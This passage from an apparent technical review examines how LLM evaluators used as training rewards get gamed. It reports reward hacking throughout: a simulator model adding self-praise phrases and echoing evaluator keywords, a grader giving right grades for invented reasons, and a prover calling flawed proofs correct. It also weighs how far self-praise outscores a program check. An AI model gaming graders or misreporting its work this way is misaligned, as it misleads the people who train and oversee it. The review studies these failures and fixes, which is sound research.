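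In all four runs, the gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The evaluator's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so with GPT-4o-mini it gave no signal to stop training.

This is useful because RLME had no method for deciding when to stop training without true answers. A likely reason it works is that a model given the criteria produces responses aimed at meeting them, while hacked responses satisfy the evaluator in other ways. This might not hold if training directly rewarded a smaller gap. The measure is also imprecise, since an error of 100 steps matters in a run whose HealthBench score peaks at step 200. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much results vary between runs.

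### When the criteria leave something out

Even when the evaluator applies the criteria well, the responses can get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the original model to the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Change after training |
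|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The criteria may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded a response for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. A criterion like "mentions the side effects" is easy to write, but no list can cover every false or irrelevant sentence a response might contain. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

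This evidence is correlational, and changing the balance of the criteria would be a better test. The models on the panel may also share biases about what makes a good response. But they reversed their own preference when they stopped using the criteria, so the evaluator's skill can't explain the whole difference.

K2's published criteria are less lopsided, since they penalise unnecessary detail and flattery, so K2 may avoid much of the growth in length. The lack of a general accuracy criterion is more worrying, because factual correctness fell in this experiment. K2's evaluator is allowed to depart from the criteria, which may partly make up for this, as the panel detected the decline when it judged without them.

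### Rewarding an honest grade

A model can also learn to judge its work from experts' grades on the same kind of task. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematical proofs, where reaching the known final answer doesn't show that the reasoning is sound. Mathematicians graded each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it had fatal flaws. An evaluator then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its grade.

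At first, the evaluator could earn the full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons, a loophole RetroAgent's critic also had. Shao, Luo and colleagues closed the loophole by training a second evaluator to check whether the faults listed by the first were real and justified the grade. The second evaluator's average score for the first's explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the first's grades stayed just as accurate.

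The model that wrote the proofs had a different problem. When it wrote and graded a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the evaluator could easily find flaws. Training therefore also rewarded it for grading itself accurately:

R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m

Here s is the evaluator's grade for the proof, s′ is the model's own grade, and m is the score for the model's explanation. If the explanation gets full marks (m = 1), the rewards are:

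| Evaluator's grade | Model claims 1 | Model claims 0.5 | Model claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

For any given proof, the model's reward is highest when its assessment agrees with the evaluator's. The model can't gain by writing a bad proof and admitting it, because a fatally flawed proof receives at most 0.24, while a complete one receives at least 0.76.

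The trained model could distinguish its better proofs from its worse ones. On hard competition problems, the evaluator gave well-above-average scores to the proofs that the model graded highest out of 32 attempts. With a lot of computing time for checking and revising, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded those proofs, so the score doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. But the experiments don't include a model trained without the reward for honest grading, so they don't show how much that reward helped.

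This approach relies less on transfer than K2's, because the experts' grades and the model's task both concern proofs. Experts are expensive, though, and automatic labels completely replaced theirs in the last two rounds of training. The evaluator examined each new proof several times, and the second evaluator checked the faults it reported. A proof got full marks if no check found a real fault. Samples of these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but a proof with an error that the evaluators consistently missed would enter the training data labelled as correct.

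### Self-praise in a simulated terminal

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (June 2026) describes a model that learned to praise its own work during training. The model simulates environments for agents, for example by reading a command and predicting what a computer terminal would print. Another model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps.

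The model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions and to repeat key terms from the evaluator's instructions. Both changes raised its score without making the simulation more accurate.

K2's ban on self-justification might not cover the first phrase, because it allows a response to describe its content and the phrase looks like ordinary terminal output. The evaluator that the phrase is meant to sway would also have to enforce the ban. The Qwen team instead told the evaluator to require an exact match wherever the correct output is predictable, so that adding praise there wouldn't raise the score. It also removed the model's reasoning before scoring, so that praise in the reasoning couldn't influence the evaluator.

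For some tasks, a program also checks the prediction and gives 0 or 25 points. The evaluator's score is five times the average over the five qualities, so it ranges from 5 to 25. The team weighted the evaluator's score and the program's score 9 to 1. If these are the weights for a single prediction, self-praise that raises the evaluator's average from 3 to 4 adds 4.5 points to the reward, while failing the program's check subtracts only 2.5. The program's check alone would be too weak to offset that gain, so the exact-match rule probably matters more. The team reports that the measures worked, but its account of self-praise doesn't include figures for how much each one helped.
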